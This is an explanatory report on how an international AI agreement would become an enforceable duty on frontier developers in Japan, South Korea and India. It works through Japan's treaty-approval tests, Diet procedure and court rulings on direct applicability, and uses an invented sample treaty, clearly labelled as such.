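# Treaty Approval and Implementation of AI Commitments in Japan, South Korea and India

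## From an international AI agreement to a duty on a developer

The duties in a treaty fall first on the states that join it. A company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models is not a party, and it can generally ignore the treaty until a country's own law imposes the same duty on it. In Japan, South Korea and India, the constitution determines who may commit the country abroad, what legal force a treaty has in domestic courts, and who may then write rules for companies. These arrangements differ between the three countries, and they determine how long a promise made at a summit takes to become a legal duty on a frontier developer, which is a company that trains or provides AI models at or near the highest capability available.

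### The five steps

There are five steps between signing an AI treaty and fining a developer. Conclusion of a treaty is the whole process by which a state takes on an international obligation. Officials negotiate a text, a minister or ambassador signs it, and the government later ratifies or accepts it. For most major treaties, signature alone does not commit the state to the duties in the text. It shows that the government intends to ratify, and in the meantime the state should do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state commits itself when it ratifies the treaty by formally notifying the other parties.

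Parliamentary approval is the vote by which a legislature permits the government to bind the state to an agreement, and it usually comes between signature and ratification. It is usually called approval in Japan and consent in South Korea, while India's government can ratify without such a vote. The vote allows the government to ratify, but it may not immediately impose any duty on a company.

Whether an international AI agreement can impose a duty on a developer depends on its force in domestic law. A concluded treaty automatically becomes part of domestic law in a monist system, but a dualist system requires a statute to give it effect. Lawyers usually class Japan and South Korea as monist and India as dualist, though court practice does not fit these categories neatly.

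Monism also helps a regulator less than it seems to, because a treaty rule can be part of domestic law and still be too vague, or too plainly meant for governments, for a court to enforce against anyone. A treaty rule is directly applicable if a court can apply it to a case without an implementing statute. A clause requiring each party to take appropriate measures against AI risks is not directly applicable. A clause requiring anyone who trains a model above a stated size to report it within 30 days comes closer, but a court would still want to know which office receives the report and what happens if nobody files it, and treaties seldom specify either. Imposing criminal punishment directly under a treaty is harder still, because in all three countries the law must define the offence and the penalty before the act is committed.

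Governments normally use an implementing statute, a domestic law that turns treaty duties into duties on persons, with powers and penalties. Where an older statute already gives the executive power over the subject, ministers can instead issue delegated rules (orders, decrees, rules or notifications) under that power. This is quicker because the legislature need not vote again, but ministers cannot go further than the older statute allows.

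Enforcement, the last step, requires an authority that can discover a breach, issue an order, impose a penalty and defend its decision in court. An official without those powers can only give administrative guidance, meaning requests or advice, which companies often follow though the law does not require them to.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows how a treaty can bind a state without binding its companies. It was the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe explains that a party may either accept the convention's own provisions for private companies or take other measures to the same end. According to the declarations collected in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial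 Intelligence*, Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", and the European Union, which ratified on 15 May 2026, said it would apply the convention's principles to private actors through its AI Act, a 2024 regulation.

A company that sells a chatbot in Germany is therefore bound by the AI Act, and a regulator would fine it under that Act. If the Union repealed the Act, it would still be obliged to the other parties to take some action on private AI once the convention was in force, but the company would very probably have no duty. Norway's declaration on private actors is as broad as the Union's, but Norway has signed the convention without ratifying it, so the declaration does not yet put a duty on any Norwegian firm either.

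### The sample agreement

The AI agreements that exist are too soft to test these steps properly, so a harder one has to be made up. The sample agreement is an invented treaty. No government has proposed it. Each party promises to put five duties into effect within its jurisdiction:

1. **Reporting.** A developer reports any training run above 10^26 operations to its government within 30 days of passing that figure.
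2. **Testing.** Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or cause biological harm.
3. **Stopping.** A developer stops a training run within 72 hours of a government order.
4. **Export licensing.** Nobody exports listed AI chips or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without a licence.
5. **Inspection.** The state admits international inspectors to data centres on its territory, and the operators let them in.

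An operation here is one arithmetic step. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 30,000 of these chips would need about 96 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold to define which models it covers.

Each duty requires something different from domestic law. Reporting needs little more than a form, an office and a penalty for failing to report. Testing needs a standard, because without one a developer can run a trivial test and claim to have complied. An order to stop a run can cost a company a great deal of money, so a court will want a clear legal basis for it. That basis must exist before the emergency, because the 72 hours leave no time to create one. Export licensing can borrow from existing controls on weapons-related goods. Inspection brings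 foreign officials into private buildings full of trade secrets, and a domestic regulator's right of entry does not clearly extend to those officials.

### Who would have to obey

Japan's domestic developers include NTT, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. In South Korea the main developers are Naver, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. India has Sarvam AI, Krutrim and BharatGen, a publicly funded project that grew out of the Indian Institutes of Technology. Users in all three countries also rely on the American providers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

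Whether the reporting duty applies depends more on the size of a training run than on the developer's nationality. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Even if Sarvam had trained every parameter on 15 trillion tokens, the run would have taken about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the reporting threshold. If other domestic developers work at a similar scale, the duty would at first apply mostly to foreign companies, which do much of their training in the United States.

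This makes the stopping duty hard to enforce abroad. The Japanese, South Korean or Indian government can order a halt to a run in a local data centre, but it cannot enforce such an order on a run in Texas unless it ties the order to something the developer wants locally, such as permission to sell. The testing duty is easier to enforce on foreign developers, because release to local users happens within the regulator's jurisdiction.

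The remaining duties also reach companies that may never train a large model. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make the high-speed memory that AI chips depend on, so the wording of the list would matter a good deal to both. Inspectors would visit the companies that run the data centres, which in all three countries include Amazon and Microsoft.

### What the three states have already accepted

Japan, South Korea and India have signed or endorsed several AI texts since 2023. None yet imposes a legally binding duty on any of the three states, let alone on a company.

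| Text | Japan | South Korea | India | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshima Process code of conduct, 2023 | Negotiated it as G7 chair | Outside the G7 | Outside the G7 | Voluntary |
| Seoul Declaration, leaders, May 2024 | Joined | Joined, as co-host | Did not join | Political |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Joined | Joined | Joined | Political |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies, May 2024 | No company among the first 16 | Naver and Samsung Electronics | No company among the first 16 | Voluntary |
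| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed, as host | Non-binding |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Not signed | Treaty, not yet in force |

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, produced the Hiroshima code during Japan's year as chair. The code lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including testing before deployment and protecting model weights. The governments addressed it directly to developers without going through domestic law, which they could do because compliance is voluntary. Even so, NTT, NEC and Preferred Networks were among the companies that filed public reports on their practices in 2025, under a scheme run for the code by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body.

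The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced separate texts from leaders, ministers and companies, and "the Seoul commitments" properly refers to the companies' text. The signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Naver and Samsung, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. This promise is the closest item in the table to the sample agreement's stopping duty. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, and a minister who disagreed could not order it to stop.

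The New Delhi Declaration has far more endorsers and commits them to less. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92, including the United States, China, Russia, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. (Fortune (2026) reported 88 just after the summit.) The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text. The endorsers mostly "take note" of an initiative or "recognize" its importance, whereas the parties to a treaty would undertake to do something. On security, they endorse "industry-led voluntary measures". Companies made their own promises at the summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) also describes as voluntary.

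The Framework Convention is the only text in the table intended to be legally binding. Japan helped draft it as an observer at the Council of Europe and signed it on 11 February 2025. South Korea and India are not listed among the signatories. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database lists only ratification by the European Union.

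Even in force, the convention would implement little of the sample agreement. According to the Council of Europe, it does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development, except where testing a system may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run that has not yet produced a product would often fall under that exclusion. Parties must assess risks to human rights and provide for remedies, and their authorities may ban certain uses of AI. These rules cover AI's effects on people once it is in use, so a government that wanted to count training runs or send in inspectors would need another treaty.

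### Binding agreements under negotiation

Governments talked a good deal about an international AI agreement in the autumn of 2026. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's September debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Erdoğan of Türkiye urged a UN convention on AI. In the same debate, President Lee of South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub to spread the technology's benefits, as Jahangir and Hendrix report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). More than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, went further on safety, calling for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and perhaps a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight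 of frontier AI models* (2026).

Opposition is just as easy to find. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that talks between countries about AI must not slide into "global governance", in a speech quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. Two months later, a General Assembly committee voted on a draft resolution about the UN's role in AI discussions outside the military field. It passed by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Fewer than half of the participating delegations voted for it, even though such a resolution would not bind states. A treaty imposing the five duties of the sample agreement would require much more of them.

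Smaller groups have moved faster, but on narrower or softer terms. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relies on that interview and mentions no written text. Nichols's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reports that Canada and other governments joined the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for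 AI safety and security* (2026) is a political declaration, so the states that joined have nothing to ratify.

The international AI process closest to a treaty concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on these systems. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate. The parties instead gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Japan, South Korea and India all belong to the convention, but each government would have to consent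 separately to a binding protocol. Its rules would concern weapons, so they would have little bearing on a company that trains a general-purpose model for civilian customers.

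## Deciding whether Japan's Diet must approve an agreement

Under Article 73(3) of Japan's Constitution, the Cabinet concludes treaties but must obtain the approval of the Diet, the national parliament. Approval normally comes before a treaty is concluded, though the article allows it to come afterwards "depending on circumstances". In practice, the Cabinet concludes many agreements without Diet approval, although a literal reading of the article would require it for anything the government agrees with another state. The Foreign Ministry makes the first decision about which agreements need approval.

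Neither the Constitution nor any statute lists which treaties need a Diet vote. Ebara, in *A Study on the Origins of the Government's Opinion*, traces the omission to April 1946, when Japanese officials agreed with the American occupation authorities to leave the question to practice. The Foreign Ministry had wanted a list in the Constitution. That June, someone wrote in the margin of a ministry briefing that a later statute could not supply the list, because it would restrict a power the Constitution gave the Diet without limit. An internal ministry paper on the question in August 1952 still did not list the treaties.

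### Ohira's three tests

Officials now rely on a statement that Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira made to the lower house's Foreign Affairs Committee on 20 February 1974. The committee had asked the ministry to explain how it handled exchanges of notes, which are paired letters that record an agreement. Ohira answered that an agreement needs the Diet's approval if it meets any one of three tests.

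The legislation test comes from Article 41, which makes the Diet the only law-making body. An agreement meets the test if Japan would have to pass a new law, or keep an existing one, to comply. For example, the UN convention on mediated settlements requires states to enforce certain settlements of cross-border commercial disputes, and Japan passed a statute in 2023 so that its courts could enforce them.

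An agreement meets the spending test if it commits Japan to spend more than the budget or existing law already allows. For example, in January 2022 Japan agreed with the United States to pay part of the cost of American forces in Japan for five years, but the Diet votes budgets one year at a time. Membership fees can also count. In 1948 Japan joined the Universal Postal Convention, its first treaty under the present Constitution. Ebara quotes the ministry's reasons for sending the convention to the Diet, which included the contributions Japan would owe and the postage its citizens would pay.

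The political test covers agreements that settle basic relations between Japan and another country, or among states generally, and that require ratification for that reason. The usual example is the 1978 Treaty of Peace and Friendship with China, which required little legislation. The 1951 security treaty with the United States would also have qualified. According to Kaji's *An Unequal Agreement*, it did not commit the United States to defend Japan, and the government had to present it as a fair bargain to win the Diet's approval.

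The tests have hardly changed in 52 years. Japan's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026), the government's reply of 18 August to a Council of Europe questionnaire, repeats them and clarifies only that amending a law counts in the same way as passing one or keeping one in force.

### What the Cabinet can conclude alone

An agreement that meets none of the tests is an administrative agreement, which the Cabinet concludes under Article 73(2), its general power to manage foreign affairs. Ohira told the committee that the government must be able to carry out such an agreement within treaties, laws and budgets the Diet has already approved. An agreement's title does not determine whether it needs Diet approval. Many administrative agreements are exchanges of notes, but an exchange of notes that required a new law would still need approval.

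The Foreign Ministry classifies the agreement and asks the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal office, whether it fits existing law. The Cabinet then approves the agreement, which can take effect on the day of signature. Japan and the United States used this procedure in 2015 for an environmental supplement to their agreement on the status of American forces.

A treaty that needs Diet approval takes longer even if no politician objects to it. If the treaty requires signature, the Bureau examines it first, the Cabinet decides to sign it, and the Cabinet later makes a separate decision to submit it to the Diet. After the Diet approves the treaty, the government still has to ratify or accept it, and the Emperor attests any instrument of ratification. In its reply, Japan called entry into force on the day of signature "practically impossible" for these treaties.

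Many of the hard cases involve existing law. An agreement needs the Diet's approval if it obliges Japan to keep a law, but not if Japan can carry it out under its present laws, and many agreements fit both descriptions. One sensible test is whether the Diet could repeal the law without putting Japan in breach. If a treaty obliges Japan to require licences for exports of AI chips, repeal would breach the treaty, so the Diet should vote. If the government promises only to use its licensing powers for as long as it has them, the Diet remains free to repeal the law, and the Cabinet has a good case for signing alone.

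### Why a treaty can pass more easily than its statute

A simple majority in the lower house is enough for the Diet to approve a treaty, because Article 61 applies the budget voting rule in Article 60 to treaties. If the upper house rejects a treaty that the lower house has approved, and a joint committee of the two houses cannot agree, the lower house's decision becomes the Diet's decision. The same happens if the upper house takes no final vote within 30 days of receiving the treaty, not counting recesses.

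Under Article 59, an ordinary bill normally needs a majority in both houses. If the upper house rejects it, the lower house can enact it only by passing it again with two-thirds of the members present. If the upper house does not act, the lower house must wait 60 days before it can treat the delay as a rejection and vote again.

Ebara notes that Japan's own Legislation Bureau added this separate rule for treaties, which was not in the occupation authorities' draft. The version that went to parliament in 1946 gave the upper house 40 days, and the final text gives it 30.

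Governments have needed this rule to get treaties approved. The lower house approved the revised security treaty with the United States on 20 May 1960, amid huge protests, and the treaty passed automatically 30 days later without an upper-house vote. In May 2009 an opposition majority in the upper house rejected an agreement on moving US Marines from Okinawa to Guam. A joint committee of the two houses failed to reach agreement, so the lower house's approval stood. Bills have been harder to pass. When the opposition also controlled the upper house in January 2008, the government could enact a law on refuelling foreign warships only by extending the session into that month and winning a two-thirds majority in the lower house.

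A government with a bare majority in the lower house could therefore win approval for an AI treaty but fail to pass the law requiring developers to follow it. Japan could then ratify the treaty but would be unable to comply with it. Ministries usually avoid this by getting the implementing law passed before ratification. This lets the upper house, which cannot block the treaty, delay ratification by holding up the bill.

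In late 2026 the danger is smaller than that suggests. The Liberal Democratic Party of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi won 316 of the 465 lower-house seats in the February election, six more than two-thirds, so it can override the upper house if its members vote together. The government is weaker in the upper house, which rejected a censure motion against the education minister by only four votes on 27 November, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Senate rejects censure motion against scandal-hit education minister* (2026). The government's supporters and the opposition held almost the same number of seats, so several independents and a small right-wing party decided the result. A vote on a minister's fundraising is a poor guide to a vote on AI, where some opposition parties might well support the government. But a contested AI bill could still lose in the upper house, or wait there for two months,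 before the lower house used its two-thirds majority.

### How much of the calendar a treaty needs

An ordinary session of the Diet lasts 150 days and opens in January. The 2024 session ran from 26 January to 23 June, according to the Liberal Democratic Party's *Results of Deliberations on Bills by Committee in the 213th Ordinary Session* (2024). A treaty would have had to leave the lower house by about 24 May to be sure of approval under the 30-day rule without an extension. A disputed bill would have had to leave a month earlier, with time left for the second vote. A treaty or bill still pending when a session closes generally lapses unless the house votes to carry it over.

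Governments extend Diet sessions when they run short of time. An extended session was still sitting on 20 July 2026, according to News On Japan's *Takaichi Enters Extended Diet Week With BOJ And Imperial Issues Unresolved*. The autumn session was also short of time. On 30 November it had less than two weeks left, and the dispute over the education minister had already delayed work on bills, according to News On Japan's *Intensifying Battle in the Final Stages of Parliamentary Session*. The next day, the lower house passed a bill to cut its seats while the government considered an extension, Nippon.com's *Lower House Passes Seat Cut Bill as Extension Eyed for Current Session* (2026) reports. If a treaty had gone to the upper house on 1 December, the 30 days would have run to 31 December.

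The Diet can approve a treaty within weeks when the government makes it a priority. The government submitted a trade agreement with the United States in mid-October 2019, and the Diet approved it on 4 December. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 15-country Asian trade pact, took about two months in the spring of 2021. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which farm groups and opposition parties strongly opposed, took nine months in 2016.

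Those periods leave out the months before submission and after the vote. The table gives the longer interval, using the Japanese Yearbook of International Law's *Chronological List of Treaties and Other International Agreements Concluded by Japan* for each year from 2021 to 2024.

| Treaty | Signed | In force for Japan | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade agreement with the United Kingdom | 23 October 2020 | 1 January 2021 | 70 days |
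| Agreement with the United States on the cost of its forces | 7 January 2022 | 1 April 2022 | 84 days |
| Space cooperation agreement with the United States | 13 January 2023 | 19 June 2023 | 157 days |
| UN convention on mediated settlements | 20 December 2018 (adopted) | 1 April 2024 | Over five years |

The two agreements approved fastest had deadlines. Britain was about to leave the European Union's trade arrangements, and the previous agreement on American forces was about to expire. Without a deadline, years can pass before the government submits a treaty to the Diet. Japan signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. An AI treaty with no fixed starting date could easily face a similar delay.

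### The five duties under the tests

The sample agreement would need the Diet's approval because at least four of its five duties meet a test for approval. A single such duty would be enough to require approval of the whole treaty.

A ministry could collect voluntary reports immediately, but compulsory reporting needs a penalty for developers that refuse. Article 73(6) bars the Cabinet from creating penalties by order unless a statute authorises them. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties, so the Diet would have to amend it or pass another law. An agreement that makes reporting compulsory would therefore meet the legislation test.

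The testing duty meets it for the same reason, and the Diet would also have to decide who sets the testing standard. A general power to manage foreign affairs could not authorize an order to stop a training run either. These two duties would probably be the most contested parts of an implementing bill.

Export licensing comes closest to what the Cabinet could agree to without the Diet. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act already requires licences for listed goods and technology, and the government can add to the list by order. Japan might therefore need no new statute for chips, and perhaps none for model weights. But the treaty would oblige Japan to keep the licensing system running, and the legislation test covers obligations to keep existing laws as well as obligations to pass new ones.

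Inspection could meet all three tests. Japanese law would have to let foreign inspectors enter private data centres and penalise operators who refused them entry. If members had to fund an inspectorate, Japan would take on a new expense, as it did with the postal convention. Inspection is less certain to meet the political test. Ohira meant that test for basic relations between states, and a treaty that opens private computing sites to international control arguably changes those relations. The agreement would need Diet approval anyway if it met either of the other two tests.

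If the Diet approved an AI treaty that let the parties raise or lower the threshold of 10^26 operations within stated limits, the Cabinet could probably agree to later changes without another Diet vote. This matters because the threshold may be out of date within a year or two. The government took a similar approach to a nuclear agreement with the United States. In 1974 Ohira recalled a promise that the government would report to the committee's directors any exchange of notes that altered the amount of enriched uranium Japan could receive.

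The government could also start applying an agreement before the Diet votes. In its reply, Japan confirms that a treaty awaiting approval can apply provisionally if its text provides for this and Japan can comply within existing laws, treaties and budgets. Of the five duties, only export licensing has much chance of being carried out within those limits.

### A version trimmed for the Cabinet alone

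A government that wanted to move quickly could ask negotiators for a text that does not need the Diet's approval. The agreement would come into force on signature and require no new spending. Each government would *ask* developers to report large training runs and test their models. It would exchange the results with other governments and, in an emergency, ask a developer to pause. It would control exports "in accordance with its laws and regulations in force". Inspectors could visit a data centre if the operator invited them.

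Japan could conclude such an agreement within weeks of the end of negotiations, and it would still be binding. Article 98 of the Constitution requires Japan to observe administrative agreements as faithfully as treaties that the Diet has approved. But Japan would mostly have promised to make requests. A large Japanese company would probably comply with a request to report, since ignoring a ministry has consequences. A company three months into an expensive training run has a much stronger reason to refuse a request to stop, and a foreign developer with little business in Japan has less to fear from ignoring a ministry.

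Without Diet approval, export licensing would remain almost intact, because the power to compel exporters already exists. Japan's commitment would be weaker, however, because the Diet could repeal the licensing law without breaching an undertaking to keep it. A smaller drawback is that Japan generally does not register administrative agreements with the United Nations, though it registers every treaty the Diet approves. A party cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN organ, including the International Court of Justice, so another party or the treaty's depositary would have to register it.

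Passing a domestic AI law first would be a better shortcut. If the Diet had already given a ministry power to demand reports and halt training, the government could agree with other states on how to use those powers, and the Cabinet would have a much stronger case for concluding the agreement without Diet approval. The Diet would not have to vote on the treaty, but it would still have to pass the bill, which is the harder vote.

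### Who checks the classification

The tests are open to criticism because the executive applies them to itself. The Foreign Ministry negotiates an agreement and then decides whether it needs the Diet's approval, and the legal office that the ministry consults also belongs to the Cabinet. No parliamentary committee has to confirm the decision. Negotiators also have some control over whether the political test applies, because it covers only agreements that require ratification, and they choose whether to require it.

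The dispute dates from the start of the post-war alliance with the United States. In 1952 the government concluded the agreement that set the terms for American bases without asking the Diet to approve it separately, although it covered matters as serious as criminal jurisdiction over American personnel. The Supreme Court accepted this in the Sunagawa case of 1959 because the Diet had approved the security treaty that authorised the agreement. The ruling suggests that if the Diet approved a broad treaty on AI, the Cabinet could have considerable freedom to conclude later agreements under it without separate approval.

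Opposition politicians have also complained that they learn too little before a text is final. The Democratic Party for the People's *Outline of a Bill to Promote the Provision of Information on Trade Negotiations* starts from the premise that the government does not give the Diet or the public the information they need about major trade talks. The bill would have required the government to report to the Diet and allowed committees to order investigations.

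Ohira's statement comes closest to a government reply. He said that an agreement's content decides its class, whatever its form, and that the Cabinet acting alone can never go beyond what the Diet has already approved. He also promised to send the committee any important administrative agreement made under an approved treaty as soon as possible after its conclusion. In *The Current Practice of Making and Applying International Agreements in Japan*, Mori (2019), a former head of the ministry's Treaties Division, defends the tests as "extremely well crafted" but accepts that Japan must keep balancing speed against democratic control. The defence is partly reasonable, since a misclassified agreement gives ministers no new power over companies. But the Diet cannot refuse an agreement if it receives the report only after the agreement has been concluded.

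### The AI convention Japan has signed

The current case is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which Japan has signed but, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, had not ratified by mid-2026. The Cabinet may still have sent the convention to the Diet, because a government can obtain approval and wait before ratifying. In April 2025, submission was probably not imminent. The Foreign Ministry's outline from that month, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), marks the convention's Japanese title as provisional, and Japanese treaties usually lose that label when they go to the Diet.

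The convention very likely needs a Diet vote. According to the Foreign Ministry, each party must let people complain to a competent authority about violations of their rights and have an impartial oversight body with adequate powers, expertise and resources. Japan might argue that its present laws and agencies already provide all this, but it would still be promising to keep them, which meets the legislation test.

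How much legislation Japan must commit to depends partly on whether it applies the convention's own provisions to private companies or chooses "other appropriate measures". *International Cooperation on AI Governance* (Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2023), written before the convention's text was final, points out that G7 ministers had endorsed "agile" and decentralised governance with many kinds of participants. A government that favours this approach would be more comfortable with other measures, and could then probably ratify without a new statute on private developers.

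Suppose the Cabinet submits the convention in the ordinary session that opens in January 2027, and Japan ratifies it on 15 June. A state that joins after the convention has entered into force must wait three months and then until the first day of the following month, so Japan would be bound from 1 October 2027. If too few other states had ratified by then for the convention to enter into force, Japan would have to wait for them.

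## What force an approved treaty has in Japanese courts

After Japan ratifies a treaty that the Diet has approved, the Emperor promulgates it and it becomes part of Japanese law without a statute repeating its contents. The basis is Article 98(2) of the Constitution, under which "treaties concluded by Japan and established laws of nations shall be faithfully observed". *Article 98 (2) of the Constitution*, Ebara's study of how the clause arose, explains that Japanese lawyers have treated these words since the war as the rule that brings treaties into domestic law. The words themselves seem only to tell the state to keep its promises. The clause grew out of the American draft, which placed treaties beside the Constitution and statutes as supreme law. The government had already told the Dutch in 1906 that a treaty took domestic effect on promulgation.

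### A rank above statutes

According to Hiromichi Matsuda's *International Human Rights Law in Constitutional Cases* (2025), the prevailing view is that treaties rank below the Constitution and above statutes. If a statute conflicts with a treaty rule that a court can apply, the court should follow the treaty, even if the Diet passed the statute later.

Most lawyers accept that treaties rank above statutes, but this ranking is harder to justify than that agreement suggests. The constitutional scholar Kazuyuki Takahashi asked why a treaty should prevail when the lower house can override the upper house more easily on a treaty than on a bill. Saito (2021), in *Reading Theories of the Domestic Application of Treaties*, reports Takahashi's suggestion that a treaty without the upper house's consent should perhaps not apply inside Japan until the Diet passes a statute. Satoshi Yamada, another constitutional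 scholar, would give all treaties the same rank as statutes. A company challenging an AI treaty approved over the upper house's objection would certainly dispute the treaty's rank.

"Near-monist" describes Japan better than "monist" because officials nearly always rely on a statute to carry out a treaty, much as they would in a dualist country.

A treaty's rank determines which rule prevails in a conflict, but it does not turn a promise by Japan into a duty on anyone else. A treaty clause providing that "each party shall ensure that developers report large training runs" would outrank every Japanese statute on AI but bind only the Japanese state. Rank also helps less in litigation than one might expect. In 1995 a missionary who had refused to give fingerprints argued before the Supreme Court that the fingerprinting law violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN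 treaty. According to Matsuda, the court treated the arguments as mere allegations that someone had broken the law, which were not a ground for appeal, and never discussed the Covenant.

### What a court asks before applying a treaty

Japanese courts usually look at what the parties intended and how precise the rule is. The Tokyo District Court set a strict standard for both in a case brought by Song Shin-do, a Korean woman whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery. She relied partly on the Forced Labour Convention. According to *Japan's Postwar Compensation Trials and International Law* (Igarashi 2006), the court required evidence, for example from the drafting history, that the parties meant the rule to establish individual rights that domestic courts could enforce. It also required those rights to be clear, definite, complete and detailed enough to need no further legislation.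 The court found that the convention met neither requirement.

The intention condition is the more doubtful of the two. Yuji Iwasawa, who wrote the leading Japanese study of the subject and later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, objects that negotiators seldom form any intention about domestic courts, so almost no treaty would meet the condition if courts insisted on it. He argues that because treaties are law in Japan, courts should presume they are applicable, as they do with statutes, unless there is a reason not to.

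The Constitution reserves some matters for statute. Article 84 requires a law for any new tax, and Article 31 requires one for criminal punishment. Even if a treaty rule on either matter were precise, a court would still look for a statute.

### Camp wages and silk neckties

The Siberian internment case contains the fullest judicial statement of these conditions. The Soviet Union held Japanese soldiers in labour camps after 1945, some for many years. Former prisoners sued Japan for unpaid camp wages and for their injuries. They relied on the 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, which requires a prisoner's own country to pay the wages that the detaining country credited to the prisoner. They also relied on a customary rule to the same effect.

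The Tokyo High Court rejected the claim in March 1993. It assumed for the sake of argument that the convention applied, and asked whether a judge could order payment under it. In the passage that Igarashi quotes, the court required more precision where a rule obliges the state to act or to spend money, or where Japan already has a similar scheme. The rule would have to specify who acquires the right, when it ends, how to claim it and how it fits with existing schemes. Few treaties contain that much detail, and the international lawyer Yoshiro Matsui thought the conditions practically impossible to meet.

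The Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the appeal on 13 March 1997 on narrower grounds. It held that the convention could not apply retroactively to men who had ceased to be prisoners before it took effect between Japan and the Soviet Union, and that the customary rule had not existed at the time. It added that paying the wages would require legislation, because compensation for war losses was a policy choice for the Diet. The court neither adopted nor rejected the High Court's test, so lawyers overstate the judgment when they cite it, as they often do, as a Supreme Court precedent on direct applicability.

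Lower courts used similar reasoning anyway. Igarashi counts about 100 judgments on war compensation by February 2006. Claimants won at least partly in only about ten, and the courts based all of those awards on domestic law, such as the Civil Code's rules on wrongful acts.

Litigants have had no more success relying on trade treaties. In 1976 the Diet made a public corporation the only body that could normally import raw silk, to protect Japanese silk farmers. Weavers in Kyoto's Nishijin district, who made cloth for neckties, then had to pay about twice the world price for their silk, while finished foreign ties could be imported freely. They sued the state for about 370 million yen. Besides making constitutional arguments, they claimed that the import monopoly violated Article 17 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), then the main world trade treaty.

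Tezuka's commentary on the Nishijin case follows the claim through three courts. In 1984 the Kyoto District Court held that the GATT's exception for emergency measures covered the monopoly. It added that even if the exception did not apply, another country could ask for consultations or retaliate, but the Japanese statute would remain valid. The Osaka High Court dismissed the appeal in 1986. The weavers had added a complaint about the prices at which the corporation sold silk, but the court held that the corporation set those prices, so the complaint could not establish that the Diet had legislated unlawfully. In 1990 the Supreme Court approved the High Court's reasoning on the GATT in one sentence of a 25-line judgment.

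The Kyoto court's answer is hard to reconcile with Article 98(2). If treaties outrank statutes, a breach should have some effect on the statute, however other countries respond. But Tezuka lists several later cases about pork tariffs in which lower courts also refused to apply World Trade Organization agreements directly, citing the separation of powers and the need to respect domestic legislation.

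### A case in which the treaty won

Litigants have had more success with the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, mostly in the lower courts. Article 14 entitles a defendant who cannot understand the court's language to a free interpreter. Japan's Code of Criminal Procedure generally requires convicted defendants to pay the costs of the trial, and a trial court had charged a foreign defendant for the interpreter. On 3 February 1993, a month before its ruling on the camp wages, the Tokyo High Court held that the Article 14 right was unconditional, so the defendant did not have to pay even after conviction.

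This claim succeeded because the Covenant specifies who has the right, what the right is, and that it is free. A judge could apply it by leaving one item off a bill, and no official needed a new power.

Four years later the Sapporo District Court ruled on the Nibutani dam, for which the government had taken land from members of the Ainu, an indigenous people of northern Japan. The court found the approval of the project unlawful because the government had given too little weight to the Ainu's right to their culture under Article 27 of the Covenant. The court let the dam stand because it was already built. The judges did not say they were applying the Covenant directly, but Saito notes that Iwasawa thinks they did so in substance.

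In both cases a person used the treaty against the state. A regulator who relied on an AI treaty against a developer would instead be asking the court to impose a new burden on a private company without a statute from the Diet. None of the rulings described here allows that.

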